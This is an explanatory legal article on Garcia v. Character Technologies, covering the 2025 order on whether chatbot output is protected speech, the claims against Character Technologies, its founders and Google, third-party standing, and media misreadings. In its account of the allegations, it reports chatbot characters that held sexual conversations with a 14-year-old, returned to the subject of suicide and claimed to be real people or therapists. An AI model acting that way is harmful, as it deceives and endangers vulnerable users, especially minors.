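# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the 2025 ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech

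## The lawsuit and the law needed to read the ruling

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had spent about ten months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed it in October 2024 in the federal district court in Orlando against the company behind the app, the company's two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case at the outset. Their main argument was that a chatbot's output, the text it produces in reply to a user, is speech. They argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, therefore blocks all of Garcia's claims.

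Judge Anne Conway issued her 49-page decision, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), on 21 May 2025. She let most of the case go forward and wrote, in the order's best-known sentence, that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech. Much in the order is provisional, because its facts come from one side and it leaves the speech question open. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had taken up that question.

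### The parties

Garcia is a lawyer who lives in Orlando. She sued on her own behalf and as the representative of her son's estate. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide.

Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, is a Delaware corporation that had its main office in Menlo Park, California. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, an early large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to generate language. According to Garcia, whose account the order repeats, the two wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness. They left that November, founded Character Technologies and put the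 first version of the app on the web almost a year later.

In May 2023 Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran its LLM, and received in exchange a convertible note, a debt that the holder can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google got a non-exclusive licence to the company's LLM, rehired both founders and hired several other key employees. Garcia based her case against Google on this history, alleging that Google had contributed technology to the app and knew the dangers. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia had also sued Google's parent, Alphabet, but told the judge at the hearing that she wished to drop Alphabet from the case.

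Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy, in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" and mentions the lawsuits from families alongside the quote. In early December the company chose a buyer for the app, the AI models and 21 million user accounts. The price was $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and a court hearing on the sale is still to come.

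### What Garcia alleged

Garcia first set out her account in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which she filed on 22 October. She amended it on 9 November, and Judge Conway ruled on the amended version. Her account is broadly the same in both.

Sewell began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. App stores then rated it suitable for children of 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen, and also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Garcia alleged that within two months he had become withdrawn and had quit his school basketball team. Later he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His sleep and schoolwork suffered. His parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety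 and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and suspected social media.

Garcia's complaints about the app itself concerned both what its characters wrote and how the company had built it. She alleged that the characters held sexual conversations with a boy who had mentioned his age in the chats, and that the Daenerys character returned to the subject of suicide after he had raised it. She also alleged that the company did not check users' ages and gave the characters human mannerisms, and that many characters insisted they were real people when a user asked. The two kinds of complaint overlap in practice, and much of the later argument over the order is about whether a court can separate them.

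On 23 February 2024, after trouble at school, Sewell's parents took away his phone. He found it on 28 February and exchanged last messages with the Daenerys character. He wrote of coming home to it, and it urged him to do so. He died by suicide that day. The order gives the year as 2025, but this is a misprint, since Garcia sued months before that date.

These are all allegations. No judge or jury found that the app caused Sewell's death, or that the conversations affected him as Garcia described, and Fortune (2026) reported that the settlement filings contained no admission of liability. The public record is also incomplete. Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's replies, and Garcia conceded that some of Sewell's chats were labeled "edited" and that she could not recover the original wording. In September 2025 she told the senators that she had still not seen some of her son's final messages,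 because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

Garcia brought several tort claims based on these facts. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. She claimed negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which makes a maker liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. She also claimed unjust enrichment, violation of Florida's consumer-protection statute and intentional infliction of emotional distress, the only claim that failed.

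### How a private lawsuit raises the First Amendment

The First Amendment restrains government, but Garcia is a private person suing a private company, Character Technologies. A newcomer may therefore wonder why the amendment is relevant.

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits over speech as well as prosecutions, a rule that goes back to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement by supporters of the civil rights movement that got some facts wrong. An Alabama jury awarded him $500,000, and the state's highest court rejected the constitutional objection on the ground that the suit was a private matter. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Alabama's courts had exercised government power by applying state law to make the newspaper pay for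 what it published, even though the case was a civil suit. The justices noted that the award was a thousand times the largest fine available under the state's criminal libel law. If the First Amendment did not apply in civil cases, a government could use damages to silence critics it was not allowed to jail.

Judge Conway did not cite *Sullivan*, and she had little need to, because the point is old and Garcia's objections, according to the order, were about other issues.

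*Sullivan* protects defendants only within limits. First, the First Amendment applies to a damages suit only when the suit would penalise speech. A court that orders a carmaker to pay for faulty brakes also exercises government power, but the carmaker has no free-speech defence. Second, a defendant can lose even when speech is at stake. After *Sullivan*, a public official can still win damages for libel by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

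Character Technologies therefore had to show that Garcia was asking the court to penalise speech. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) summarised both sides' briefs shortly before the ruling. The company argued that its users have a right to receive speech, whatever its source. It also cited earlier cases in which courts had dismissed tort claims against media and technology companies to protect viewers and listeners. Garcia replied that words count as speech only when they reflect a human's intention to communicate, and that an LLM's output reflects no such intention.

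### What a motion to dismiss asks

The defendants made these arguments in motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a suit because the complaint states no valid legal claim. These motions normally come before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so the judge has no body of evidence to weigh. Under the federal rules, she assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether the plaintiff would then be entitled to a remedy.

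The Supreme Court set limits on this assumption in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The alleged facts must make the claim plausible, and a judge need not accept a legal conclusion that a plaintiff has labelled a fact. Judge Conway therefore had to assume the factual allegation that the app did not check ages, but she had to test the legal conclusion that Google is liable for what followed.

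The order is easy to misread because its background section presents allegations as flatly as a judge might state findings after a trial. It says that Sewell "became addicted to the app", for example, though Judge Conway notes in the opening lines that the facts come from Garcia's amended complaint. She later considered the allegation that Google had access to Sewell's personal data, and remarked that discovery might show it to be untrue, but let the claim stand. When a judge denies a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can go on to try to prove her case, and the defendants can generally raise the same defences again once there is evidence.

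The speech question fits this scheme awkwardly. Whether output is "speech" is a question of law, so assuming Garcia's factual claims are true does not answer it. But the answer may well depend on how the chatbot works and who decides what it writes, and Judge Conway had mainly Garcia's version of those facts.

### How the chatbot produces its words

An LLM starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. The trained model takes any text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same message can therefore get different replies, and nobody at the company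 writes the individual replies.

A Character.AI character is largely extra text that guides this process. Naming a character Albert Einstein, for example, makes replies in the manner of Einstein more probable. The user who creates a character supplies a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer "definition", which most often contains sample dialogue. Anyone chatting can also write a "persona" describing themselves. The company trained the original model, chose how to tune it, and designed the screen on which the conversation appears, including the three dots that make a character seem to be typing.

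How much control each side has is less clear. Garcia alleged that the greeting is the only line a human user writes, that the LLM generates everything after it, and that patterns from training often override the creator's instructions. Her example was a character that behaved sexually although its creator had told it not to. Judge Conway accepted the main point for the purposes of the motion. She wrote that custom characters rely primarily on the company's programming and training data, and that the influence of a user's persona is uncertain.

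Garcia had a reason to stress the company's control. A federal statute, Section 230, shields online services from liability for what other people post, and she argued from the start, in her complaint, that the harmful words were the company's own. This is in tension with her later argument that the output expresses nobody's intention. Bomboy quotes her lawyers as writing that the LLMs "have no intentions in the sense that humans do". The two positions can be reconciled, since a company may closely control a machine without meaning to say any particular sentence it produces. Still, the more the words belong to Character Technologies, the more natural it is to ask whether they are also its speech.

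### Timeline

Most of the litigation dates come from the order, the footnotes to Garcia's testimony, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, Law360's running list of developments in the case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | Sewell Setzer III starts using Character.AI, by Garcia's account |
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell dies |
| 2 August 2024 | Character Technologies announces its $2.7 billion deal with Google |
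| 22 October 2024 | Garcia files suit in Orlando |
| 9 November 2024 | Garcia files the amended complaint on which the order rules |
| 24 January 2025 | Character Technologies moves to dismiss; the founders and Google file motions of their own |
| 28 April 2025 | Judge Conway hears oral argument |
| 21 May 2025 | The court files the order, which Judge Conway signed the day before |
| 1 July 2025 | Garcia files a second amended complaint |
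| July 2025 | Judge Conway refuses permission for an immediate appeal |
| 7 January 2026 | The parties notify the court that they have agreed to settle |

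## What the order decided for each claim and each defendant

Judge Conway's rulings fill less than two pages at the end of the order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She ends the case against Alphabet, grants the other defendants' motions on one claim and denies them on the rest, and gives those defendants until 10 June 2025 to answer the complaint. The rulings do not mention speech or the First Amendment, and her reasons are in the preceding pages. The order is reported at 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157, according to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

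Judge Conway dismissed the emotional-distress claim "without leave to amend", so Garcia could not revise it. She dismissed the claims against Alphabet "without prejudice", which left Garcia free to sue it later. All other claims went forward as "remaining claims", which are identified only in the body of the order.

The order's headings follow a formula, as in "Plaintiff sufficiently alleges that Google is liable for aiding and abetting". Here, "Plaintiff sufficiently alleges" means that Google would be liable if Garcia could prove her facts.

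The table covers the claims that Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists from the amended complaint. Failure to warn has its own row because Judge Conway discussed it separately.

| Claim or defendant | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Goes on | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it |
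| Negligence | Goes on | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence per se (breach of a statute) | Goes on | Neither side properly argued whether the chats broke the statute |
| Failure to warn | Goes on | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Goes on | Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real and that Sewell believed it |
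| Unjust enrichment | Goes on | Sewell's fees and data may have been worth more than what he got in return |
| Wrongful death, survivorship, loss of filial consortium | Go on | No separate analysis |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Ends, with no leave to amend | No outrageous conduct of the kind Florida law requires, and none aimed at Garcia |
| Character Technologies | Stays in the case | Only the emotional-distress claim fails |
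| Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | Stay in for now | They may renew their jurisdiction objection after 90 days |
| Google | Stays in the case | Garcia adequately alleged that it made a component and that it aided and abetted |
| Alphabet | Leaves the case | Garcia asked to drop it |

### How firmly the claims survived

Some of these claims survived because Garcia's allegations were sufficient, and at least one survived because the lawyers had barely argued it. Google and the founders also argued that the whole complaint was a "shotgun pleading", one so jumbled that the defendants cannot tell who is accused of what. Google pointed out that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as a single entity. Judge Conway conceded that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought it gave the defendants fair notice.

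The negligence per se claim is the weakest of the claims that survived. It treats the breach of a statute as negligence in itself, and the statute here is a Florida criminal law against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Judge Conway left open whether typed role-play counts as simulated sexual activity, because both sides had offered only bare assertions. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of the order, raises two more questions that she did not address: how the defendants could have had the state of mind the statute requires, and how far the First Amendment protects sexual but non-obscene material shown to minors.

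Against the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to allege this. The issue could easily have come up again later, because under Florida law a plaintiff who did not read a product's warning label cannot show that a better one would have prevented the harm. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning in the app, since her son was the user.

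The consumer-protection claim survived on only one of the two deceptions Garcia described. The complaint cited characters that insisted they were real people and characters labelled as psychologists or therapists. The claim requires that the deception harmed the victim, and Judge Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Sewell took the therapist characters for licensed professionals. Garcia had alleged that he believed the characters were real, so the claim went forward on that basis. Goldman objects that a character's lines are part of the entertainment, not marketing, which raises the speech question again.

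Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone has unfairly kept a benefit. The benefit here was Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, and the defendants replied that he had received the app's features in exchange. Judge Conway would not yet say that the exchange was adequate. Goldman objects that courts do not weigh the adequacy of a bargain in ordinary contract law, and that almost every business keeps user data to improve what it sells. His point about data is strong, but his point about contract law is weaker because Garcia had disowned any contract Sewell made as a minor, and Judge Conway took the word "adequate" from a Florida decision on unjust enrichment.

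The emotional-distress claim failed for two reasons. Florida courts set a very high bar for "outrageous" conduct and typically require offensive physical contact, but Sewell interacted with the chatbots only through a screen. The conduct must also be directed at the plaintiff, or at a close relative while the plaintiff is present, and Garcia didn't know about the conversations at the time. Goldman wonders why Judge Conway separated mother from son when Garcia was also suing on behalf of her son's estate. He has a point about the second reason, but the lack of physical contact defeats the estate's claim too. Judge Conway's reasoning does not include Futurism's explanation that such distress is hard to prove when the person who suffered it has died.

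The order does not separately discuss the claims for wrongful death, survivorship, or loss of filial consortium. In Florida, a wrongful death claim depends on an underlying wrong, such as negligence, so it could proceed as long as one of the other claims did. Survivorship lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought, and loss of filial consortium is a parent's claim for the lost companionship of a child.

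### Why the founders stayed in the case

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court lacked personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over them as defendants. Garcia conceded that the court had no direct jurisdiction over the founders under either Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants or the Constitution's guarantee of due process. She relied on the alter-ego exception, under which a court with jurisdiction over a company can also have it over a shareholder who has used the company as an extension of himself.

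The exception applies when a shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and injured the plaintiff through that misuse. Lawyers call this "piercing the corporate veil". Florida courts rarely do it, because limiting owners' liability is a main purpose of a corporation.

Judge Conway did not decide whether Garcia had met the alter ego test. The founders' sworn statements had not addressed the theory. They explained that they had not known Garcia was relying on it, since her complaint never used the phrase "alter ego". Judge Conway agreed that the phrase was missing but found allegations that "conceivably could support" the theory, such as the claim that the founders set up the company to bypass Google's safety rules and later returned to Google, leaving a shell behind. She therefore denied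 the founders' objection for the time being, let Garcia collect evidence on the point, and allowed the founders to object again after 90 days. In a later footnote about the founders, she included the qualifier "if the Court has jurisdiction".

The judge gave Garcia time to look for evidence that might justify piercing the corporate veil. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* incorrectly says that she "pierced the corporate veil by keeping the Character.AI co-founders as defendants".

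The question remained open, and Shazeer renewed his objection on 19 August 2025, after handing over about 430 documents. He argued that the exception applies only when the company itself is based in Florida. He added that Character Technologies had a board, outside accountants and about $193 million from investors, and he swore that he had become a minority shareholder in March 2023, the month before Sewell started using the app. Garcia's lawyers answered that he had been chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder. They also told the court that it had already found their alter-ego theory viable, though the court's phrase, "conceivably could support", was much weaker. Garcia attached both filings to her Senate testimony.

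In December 2025, Garcia was still fighting a founder's attempt to leave the case, Law360 reported. The parties settled the next month, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida closed the case, apparently without ruling on the renewed objection.

### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia needed a legal route around Google's defence that the app was not its product, and she offered two.

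One theory of Google's liability was that it had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part was defective and caused the harm. Even if the part was sound, its maker is liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product's design and the combination created the defect that caused the harm. In 2006, a federal judge in the same district held that a seat supplier does not meet this second test just by designing seats with a carmaker, because most parts are made to fit a finished product.

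Garcia therefore had to identify something that Google contributed. Her complaint alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google". Judge Conway reasoned that if this meant only that the founders had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, the theory failed. She compared it to an earlier case in which the judge refused to treat brand-name drug companies as component suppliers when a generic drug maker had copied their labels. But Garcia also alleged that Google itself contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that allegation, taken as true, was enough to support the theory.

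For the claim that Google participated in building the component into the app, Judge Conway relied on Garcia's allegations about cloud computing. Garcia alleged that without Google's specialised chips the app "wouldn't be a product". She also alleged that the model was defective because it behaved so much like a human that Sewell read too much meaning into its words.

This is the least supported part of the ruling. Renting out the computers that run a model is different from helping to build one's own model into someone else's app, but Judge Conway moved from the first to the second in one sentence. The dates are also a problem. By Garcia's own account, the cloud partnership began in May 2023, months after the app launched and a few weeks after Sewell started using it. Shazeer swore in an August 2025 declaration that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied the vast majority of the company's computing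 power until March 2023.

Shazeer also swore that the company had built a new model, based on research he had published while at Google but containing none of Google's trade secrets or proprietary code or data. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and no court tested the statement. If a jury had believed him, Garcia's theory would have rested only on the use of public technology, a version Judge Conway had already rejected.

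Goldman fears that under this reasoning any company that lets others build on its language model could be strictly liable for whatever they build. The ruling does not go quite that far, because Garcia still had to prove a defect and either a faulty part or substantial participation. But a company that licenses its model to app makers and helps them install it would have reason to worry.

### Google as a helper and a beneficiary

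Garcia also claimed that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google knew of it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. This claim requires actual knowledge, which a plaintiff may prove by circumstantial evidence, but showing that a defendant ignored warning signs or should have known is not enough. Google objected that the theory made no sense for strict product liability, where even the manufacturer need not know of the defect. Judge Conway answered that a plaintiff can still show that the helper knew.

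Judge Conway inferred Google's knowledge from the company's own research. Google employees had studied the dangers of its language models, including that people would mistake generated text for the words of someone accountable for what they say. She compared this to a case in which a federal appeals court let a claim against Wells Fargo proceed because the bank's fraud investigator had examined a swindler's accounts and found unusual activity.

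The comparison is imperfect because the bank had examined the swindler's accounts, whereas Google's staff had examined Google's own models. The inference works only if Character.AI was essentially LaMDA, as Garcia alleged. Goldman adds that evidence of later fixes by either company could have invalidated the inference.

The main obstacle to finding substantial assistance was *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2023. Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The justices ruled for the companies, largely because ISIS had used publicly available services in the same way as other users. Judge Conway thought Google's cloud services were different. Google offered them only to "highly sophisticated parties", she wrote, and had tailored them to Character Technologies'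 needs. She also pointed to the amount and duration of the help and the close relationship between the two companies.

A month later, the technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) criticized this distinction in a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that "tailored" seemed to mean only that Character Technologies had picked and configured tools from Google's public catalogue, as any business customer does. They warned that other cloud companies, and firms that handle payments or messaging for websites, would face the same risk. Shazeer's declaration gives them some support, since he described the deal as the result of a competitive process that included another provider.

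The trade groups are right that selling to businesses is a poor test, because a routine service can have only expert customers. But they overstated the risk of suits based "solely" on how a customer uses a tool, because Judge Conway also relied on Google's alleged knowledge of the danger and its history with the founders. Few cloud providers have rehired a customer's founders or rejected an earlier version of the customer's product on safety grounds.

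Judge Conway separately allowed the unjust enrichment claim against Google to proceed. Florida law requires the plaintiff to have given the benefit directly to the defendant. Garcia argued that Google had benefited from access to models trained on users' conversations, but the judge rejected this theory as too indirect. The claim survived because Garcia also alleged that Google could access the user data itself, including Sewell's.

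### How reporters and lawyers misread the result

The order left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, but several headlines and reports presented the question as decided. Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) began by saying that the company "cannot use a free speech defense". In *Judge* (2025), the legal news service Mealey's reported that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech". The law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) has a similar headline, although its summary correctly describes the denial of a motion to dismiss.

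Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech, and the heading of that passage ends with "at this stage". She left the question open rather than ruling that the output is not speech. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, so they had to persuade her, and they had not.

In her ruling on unjust enrichment, the judge wrote that she was "not prepared at this stage" to call what Sewell got for his data adequate. Nobody reported this as a finding that free access to an app is inadequate payment for personal data, and such a report would have been wrong. Her use of the same phrase about speech should likewise not be read as a finding that chatbot output is not speech.

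The order gives some support to the stronger reading, that chatbot output is not speech. Judge Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why an LLM's words are speech, and she leaned towards doubting that they are. Her refusal to hold that they are speech also meant that the company had to keep defending a suit it believed the First Amendment barred. But Garcia's lawyers claimed more than they had won. Matthew Bergman told Courthouse News that this was the first time a court had "ruled that AI chat is not speech". The Tech Justice Law Project, which also represented Garcia, wrote that Judge Conway had "correctly concluded" that outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, but she made no such finding. Garcia was more careful before the senators, telling them that the court had "so far rejected" the company's arguments.

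One widely read Associated Press story, Payne's (2025) *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free-speech rights*, erred in both directions. The headline overstated the company's loss, though the story immediately qualified it with "at least for now". The story then overstated the company's success by reporting that Judge Conway had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech". The judge had called that right "purported" and allowed the company to argue for it. Less dramatic headlines were more accurate, such as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

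People make the same kind of mistake about the rulings on Google and the founders. The left column of the table gives accurate statements, and the right column gives a common or tempting exaggeration of each.

| The order supports this | The order does not support this |
|---|---|
| The First Amendment defence was not enough to end Garcia's suit in May 2025 | A chatbot's output is not protected speech |
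| Google could be liable as a component maker and as an aider and abettor if Garcia proved her allegations | Google is liable for Sewell's death |
| The founders had to stay in the case while Garcia gathered evidence on jurisdiction | The judge pierced the corporate veil |

Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app's design. Mealey's also reported that an AI chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law", which is only partly right.

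## Whose free-speech rights the company could assert

Before considering whether the chatbot's output is speech, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whose free-speech rights the defendants could assert. The defendants relied on the rights of Character.AI's users. Garcia objected that they could not assert the rights of people who were not defending the case. Judge Conway rejected the objection, so the defendants won the first step of their First Amendment argument.

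### Four possible holders of the right

The free-speech rights could have belonged to the chatbot, the company that built it, the user who reads its replies, or the user who writes the messages and character descriptions that shape them. The same person usually reads and writes, but the arguments for the two roles differ.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which the free-speech group filed to support the company's request for an immediate appeal, notes that no party had claimed free-speech rights for a chatbot in this case or in any other the group knew of. Bomboy described part of the company's argument as touching on the chatbots' own "speech" rights. But the company based that part on Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers", which supports the rights of readers at least as much as those of machines.

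Judge Conway ruled that the chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own, writing in footnote 8 of the order that it is not "a 'person' and is therefore not protected by the Bill of Rights". The quoted words come from *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1983 appeal about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech and asked the public for contributions. When police in Augusta, Georgia, insisted that the owners buy a business licence, they sued, partly on free-speech grounds. The appeals court refused to hear a claim on the cat's behalf. It joked that because Blackie "can clearly speak for himself", his owners had no need to assert his rights even if he had any.

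Garcia's lawyers called *Miles* "a large obstacle" for the defendants. The company correctly answered that the passage was a humorous footnote that did not deal with listeners. A ruling that a cat has no rights does not decide whether passers-by have a right to hear him. Footnote 8 is just as narrow, since it rejects a claim that nobody had made. It is also consistent with the law elsewhere. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that wherever the law has addressed the question, it treats AI systems as objects and not as holders of rights. But one sentence from a trial judge will not end the discussion, and *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) lists the constitutional rights of AI among the unanswered questions.

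Character Technologies was a more obvious candidate, because corporations have First Amendment rights and it could have argued that the output was its own speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson outlined this argument in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). An AI company chooses its model's training data and uses human feedback to encourage some replies and discourage others, much as a publisher shapes a newspaper by hiring reporters. They thought the question was difficult, though, because the people at the company do not write the replies and often could not have predicted them.

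The defendants did not make this argument, which Goldman called "an interesting choice". They may have avoided it partly because a company claiming the chatbot's words as its own expression would have had to show that someone there meant to express something by them. It would also have had to claim sexual messages to a 14-year-old as its own speech. Relying on users' rights avoided both problems. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, thought the users' right "critical" to the defence because it let the court avoid asking who or what was speaking.

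FIRE later complained that the order ignored the developer's expression, but conceded in a footnote that the defendants had raised only the rights of users. Judges generally decide the arguments that the parties make, so the omission is due more to the defendants' choice of argument than to Judge Conway.

Users are also authors, since they write their half of every conversation and many create characters. In its motion, as quoted by Law360, the company mentioned the rights of millions of users "to engage in and receive protected speech", and "engage in" could cover what they write and create. However, the argument Judge Conway addressed was about users' right to receive speech.

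One can reasonably argue that the user is the author of a chatbot's output. Volokh and colleagues compare AI programs to cameras. Several appeals courts have protected people who film the police, because a recording is material for the person's own later speech, and a program that helps someone draft a text serves the same purpose. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case with the Center for Democracy and Technology, also argues that output can reflect users' expressive choices.

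The comparison works better for an essay that a user edits and publishes than for role-play. *Legal Personhood The First Amendment Part 1*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that a user can predict or choose an LLM's output much less than a musician can predict or choose an instrument's. Garcia was also not suing over anything Sewell had typed.

That left the users, and the company based its argument on their rights as readers. Users are people with rights, and they stood to lose something because Garcia wanted a court order changing how the characters behave, as well as money. The company said such an order would stop characters from seeming to be real people or telling stories, according to *Letting Tech Companies Assert Their Users’ Online First Amendment Rights Is Vital* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

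Judge Conway agreed that courts "regularly recognize" the rights of listeners. One of her examples was *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in which a federal judge in Florida refused to hold broadcasters liable for violence by a minor who was allegedly addicted to violent television. The facts partly resemble those in Garcia's case, although the programmes were made by people.

### The test for asserting someone else's rights

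A person in court may ordinarily assert only her own rights. The exception is third-party standing, which lets a litigant rely on the rights of people who are not parties. Judge Conway took the test from *Kowalski v. Tesmer*, a Supreme Court decision of 2004. It has two conditions:

- The litigant has a "close" relationship with the person who holds the right.
- Some "hindrance" makes it difficult for that person to protect the right himself.

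*Kowalski* also says that courts can be "quite forgiving" about these conditions, and Judge Conway relied on two situations in which they are.

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a licensed beer vendor assert young men's right to equal treatment. The vendor was challenging an Oklahoma law that barred the sale of 3.2 percent beer to men under 21, but to women only if they were under 18. The justices said that courts had "uniformly permitted" vendors to defend the rights of people seeking access to what they sell. Judge Conway cited the case alongside *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), in which a lecturer challenged his conviction for supplying contraceptives to an unmarried student. The Supreme Court let him rely on the rights of unmarried people to whom the law denied contraceptives.

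The other situation is a dispute about speech. In *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984), a for-profit fundraiser asserted the free-speech rights of charities. A charity could have sued on its own, so the claim had trouble meeting the hindrance condition. The Supreme Court allowed it anyway, reasoning that First Amendment concerns justify relaxing the limits on standing. Courts rule this way because they worry that speech will be lost if everyone has to wait for the ideal litigant.

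Judge Conway applied these precedents in one short paragraph, calling Character Technologies "analogous" to the beer vendor and the lecturer. Garcia wanted restrictions on the company's distribution of Character.AI to its users, just as Oklahoma had restricted the vendor's sales to young men, so the company could assert its users' free-speech rights. She made no separate finding that the company and its users were close, or that anything hindered the users from protecting themselves, which the more forgiving approach to vendors did not require.

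### How well the beer comparison holds

The result is sound, I think most lawyers would say, but the comparison is looser than the order suggests.

The comparison holds on the points that matter most for standing. A company facing damages and a court order has strong reason to argue hard for access to its app, and an ordinary user has little chance of joining a mother's lawsuit against it. The company's position is closer to the lecturer's than to the vendor's, because the lecturer was also defending himself against a legal penalty.

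But users have a right to receive the chatbot's output only if that output is speech, whereas young men's right to equal treatment did not depend on what beer is. Judge Conway acknowledged this open question by putting "speech" in quotation marks. *Munson* has a similar problem, since it relaxes the rules for First Amendment cases, and the parties disagreed about whether this was one. The ruling can stand without *Munson* because the vendor cases do not depend on whether this is a First Amendment case.

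The users' interests are also more divided than those of the beer buyers, since Garcia was suing for the estate of a user. In her Senate testimony, she objected to companies insisting on chatbots that send sexually explicit messages to minors "because their users want such experiences". Her objection is a reason to doubt how far the users' right extends, particularly for children, but it does not disqualify the company from asserting that right.

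Judge Conway concluded that "Defendants," including Google, can assert the users' rights, but she did not explain why Google can. The heading of this part of the order and the comparison with the vendor mention only Character Technologies. Google denies distributing the app, so it is not an obvious party to assert the rights of the app's users.

AEI welcomes the ruling and compares it with *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, in which another federal judge in Florida let two trade associations assert the rights of young social media users. The associations were challenging a state law that barred children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms. That case supports Judge Conway's decision on standing. It is less helpful on whether chatbot output is protected speech, because people write most of the posts on social media.

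Footnote 8 excludes the chatbot as a holder of free-speech rights, but a corporation can still claim that the output is its own speech. AEI therefore goes too far in suggesting that the footnote left the defendants dependent on their users' rights.

### Whether readers can have a right to words that nobody said

Two years before the order, Volokh and colleagues made the fullest early argument that AI companies can assert their users' rights as listeners. They drew on earlier work by the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, and considered listeners' rights the strongest ground for protecting AI output.

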